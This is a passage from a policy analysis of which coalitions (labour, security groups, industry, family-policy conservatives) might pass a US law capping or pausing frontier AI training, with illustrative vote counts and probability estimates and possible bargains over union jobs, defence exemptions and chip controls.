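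| Safety advocates and security groups | Republicans worried about China or weapons, centrist Democrats | Progressives who distrust the Pentagon or want a treaty first | A capability threshold with classified tests, chip controls and a defence exemption |
| Safety advocates, labour and security groups | Some of both, but fewer than the sum | Members who reject one partner's terms | Testing, incident reporting and an emergency power to halt training |
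| Industry with any of these | Many Republicans, centrist Democrats, perhaps the president | Progressives and family-policy conservatives who distrust the companies | Thresholds that leading companies expect to meet, with limits on state laws |

Labour would help mainly by holding Democrats together. When a bill needs 60 votes, keeping a wavering Democrat is worth as much as winning a Republican and is probably easier. Michigan has already elected politicians who might lead such a coalition. William Lawrence won a House seat after campaigning against local data centres and calling for a pause on AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new senator, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. During the campaign he held a public conversation with Shawn Fain, president of the auto workers' union, though Bomey quotes Fain only on companies that use technology to cut jobs.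 Even if every Democrat supported the bill, the coalition would be four votes short in the Senate.

Security groups could win those votes. A former general or a biosecurity specialist who testified that a model could help someone build a weapon would give Republican senators a reason unrelated to progressive politics to support a limit. In exchange, the limit would involve more secrecy, more exceptions and a harder line on China. Some progressives would withdraw their support, but perhaps not many, since Sanders and Casar's bill already includes export controls.

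A coalition of every ally may gain fewer votes than its members would gain separately. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a bill starts with 50 senators. Labour's terms win five more and lose one, and the security groups' terms win nine and lose three. If these effects added up, the bill would have 60 votes. But if four of the nine senators won by the security groups' terms refused to vote for job guarantees, it would have 56 and fail. A broad bill would also pass through more committees, and the House might not create one panel to handle all of it. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders had lobbied against such a panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

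Industry could bring the most votes, and it has the best chance of getting the president's signature, since Trump has already signed the White House Accord with its leaders. But the limit it would support might also be the weakest. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, but companies could still train them. AI companies would probably ask Congress to override state laws in return for their support, which would lose votes on the right as well as the left.

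Conservative family groups have organised to prevent that. Gorge News Center's *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (2026) describes the Alliance for a Better Future, whose policy council includes members from the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies. The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on protecting children from AI and preserving state laws. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety. These groups could be useful allies for a pause but would probably leave a coalition that traded away state child-safety laws to get one.

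The coalition most likely to pass a law may therefore not be the one most likely to produce a pause. If the industry coalition has a 30 per cent chance of passing its law, and that law has a 10 per cent chance of stopping a training run, the combined chance is 3 per cent. A labour coalition with a 3 per cent chance of passing a much stricter law, which has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a run, has almost the same combined chance, at 2.7 per cent. A security coalition with a 10 per cent chance of passing a law that has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a run would do better than either, at 5 per cent. These figures are illustrative too, and the order could easily reverse if the companies would accept strict thresholds.

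### Bargains that might widen support

The construction unions have the clearest demand, which is work. Suppose a training cap reduced data-centre construction by 15 per cent. A union with 20,000 members on such sites would need other jobs for about 3,000 of them. Congress could pay for power lines, grid repairs or public buildings, and require union wages. For the offer to be believable, the money would have to be in the same law as the cap and start flowing before the cap took effect. The moratorium bill instead promises union jobs for later.

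The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that might form part of such a bargain. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. If faster permits led to more power projects, electricians would have work that didn't depend on frontier training. But if Congress passes the bill separately, the unions will get that work without giving anything in return. Senator Warner's proposed workforce fund could make a bargain harder still. Its money would come from the depreciation of data-centre equipment, so retraining schemes would have more to spend if companies kept building.

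Defence agencies might ask for an exemption. Letting them keep using and adjusting existing models would weaken a pause only a little. Letting them train new frontier models would weaken it much more, because the Pentagon buys its models from the same companies that the cap is supposed to restrain. A company could train a larger model under a military contract and use what it learned in its next commercial one. China would also demand the same exemption or refuse to match the limit. The crisis figures given earlier were a 40 per cent chance of US adoption and a 50 per cent chance of Chinese matching. If a broad exemption raised adoption to 50 per cent but cut matching to 35, the chance of both would fall from 20 to 17.5 per cent. Commanders would be less happy with an exemption that required inspectors from the other side to count the chips at military sites, but it might reduce the chance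 of Chinese matching by less.

Pairing chip controls with a cap looks more promising, because controls that slow China down address Johnson's objection. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to replace him as Speaker in January, both support chip restrictions, and Sanders and Bannon have both called for some version of them. A cap could also end automatically if American agencies found that a Chinese developer had passed an agreed level of capability. Republicans who fear a race would then be voting for a limit that lasts only while the United States is ahead.

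However, Congress seems likely to pass the chip controls in December as part of the defence bill, without a cap. Legislators who care mainly about China would then have what they wanted and less reason to bargain. Supporters of a cap would still benefit, because the controls would help a later pause.

Whether the controls are permanent will affect what the United States can offer China. If Congress permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips, the president could not promise to lift the ban in exchange for a verified pause without a new law. If the president could instead suspend the ban once inspectors had confirmed that Chinese training had stopped, Beijing would have a reason to let the inspectors in. But Bannon and many Republicans want the controls because they don't trust Beijing, and they would be the hardest to persuade that it had kept the deal.
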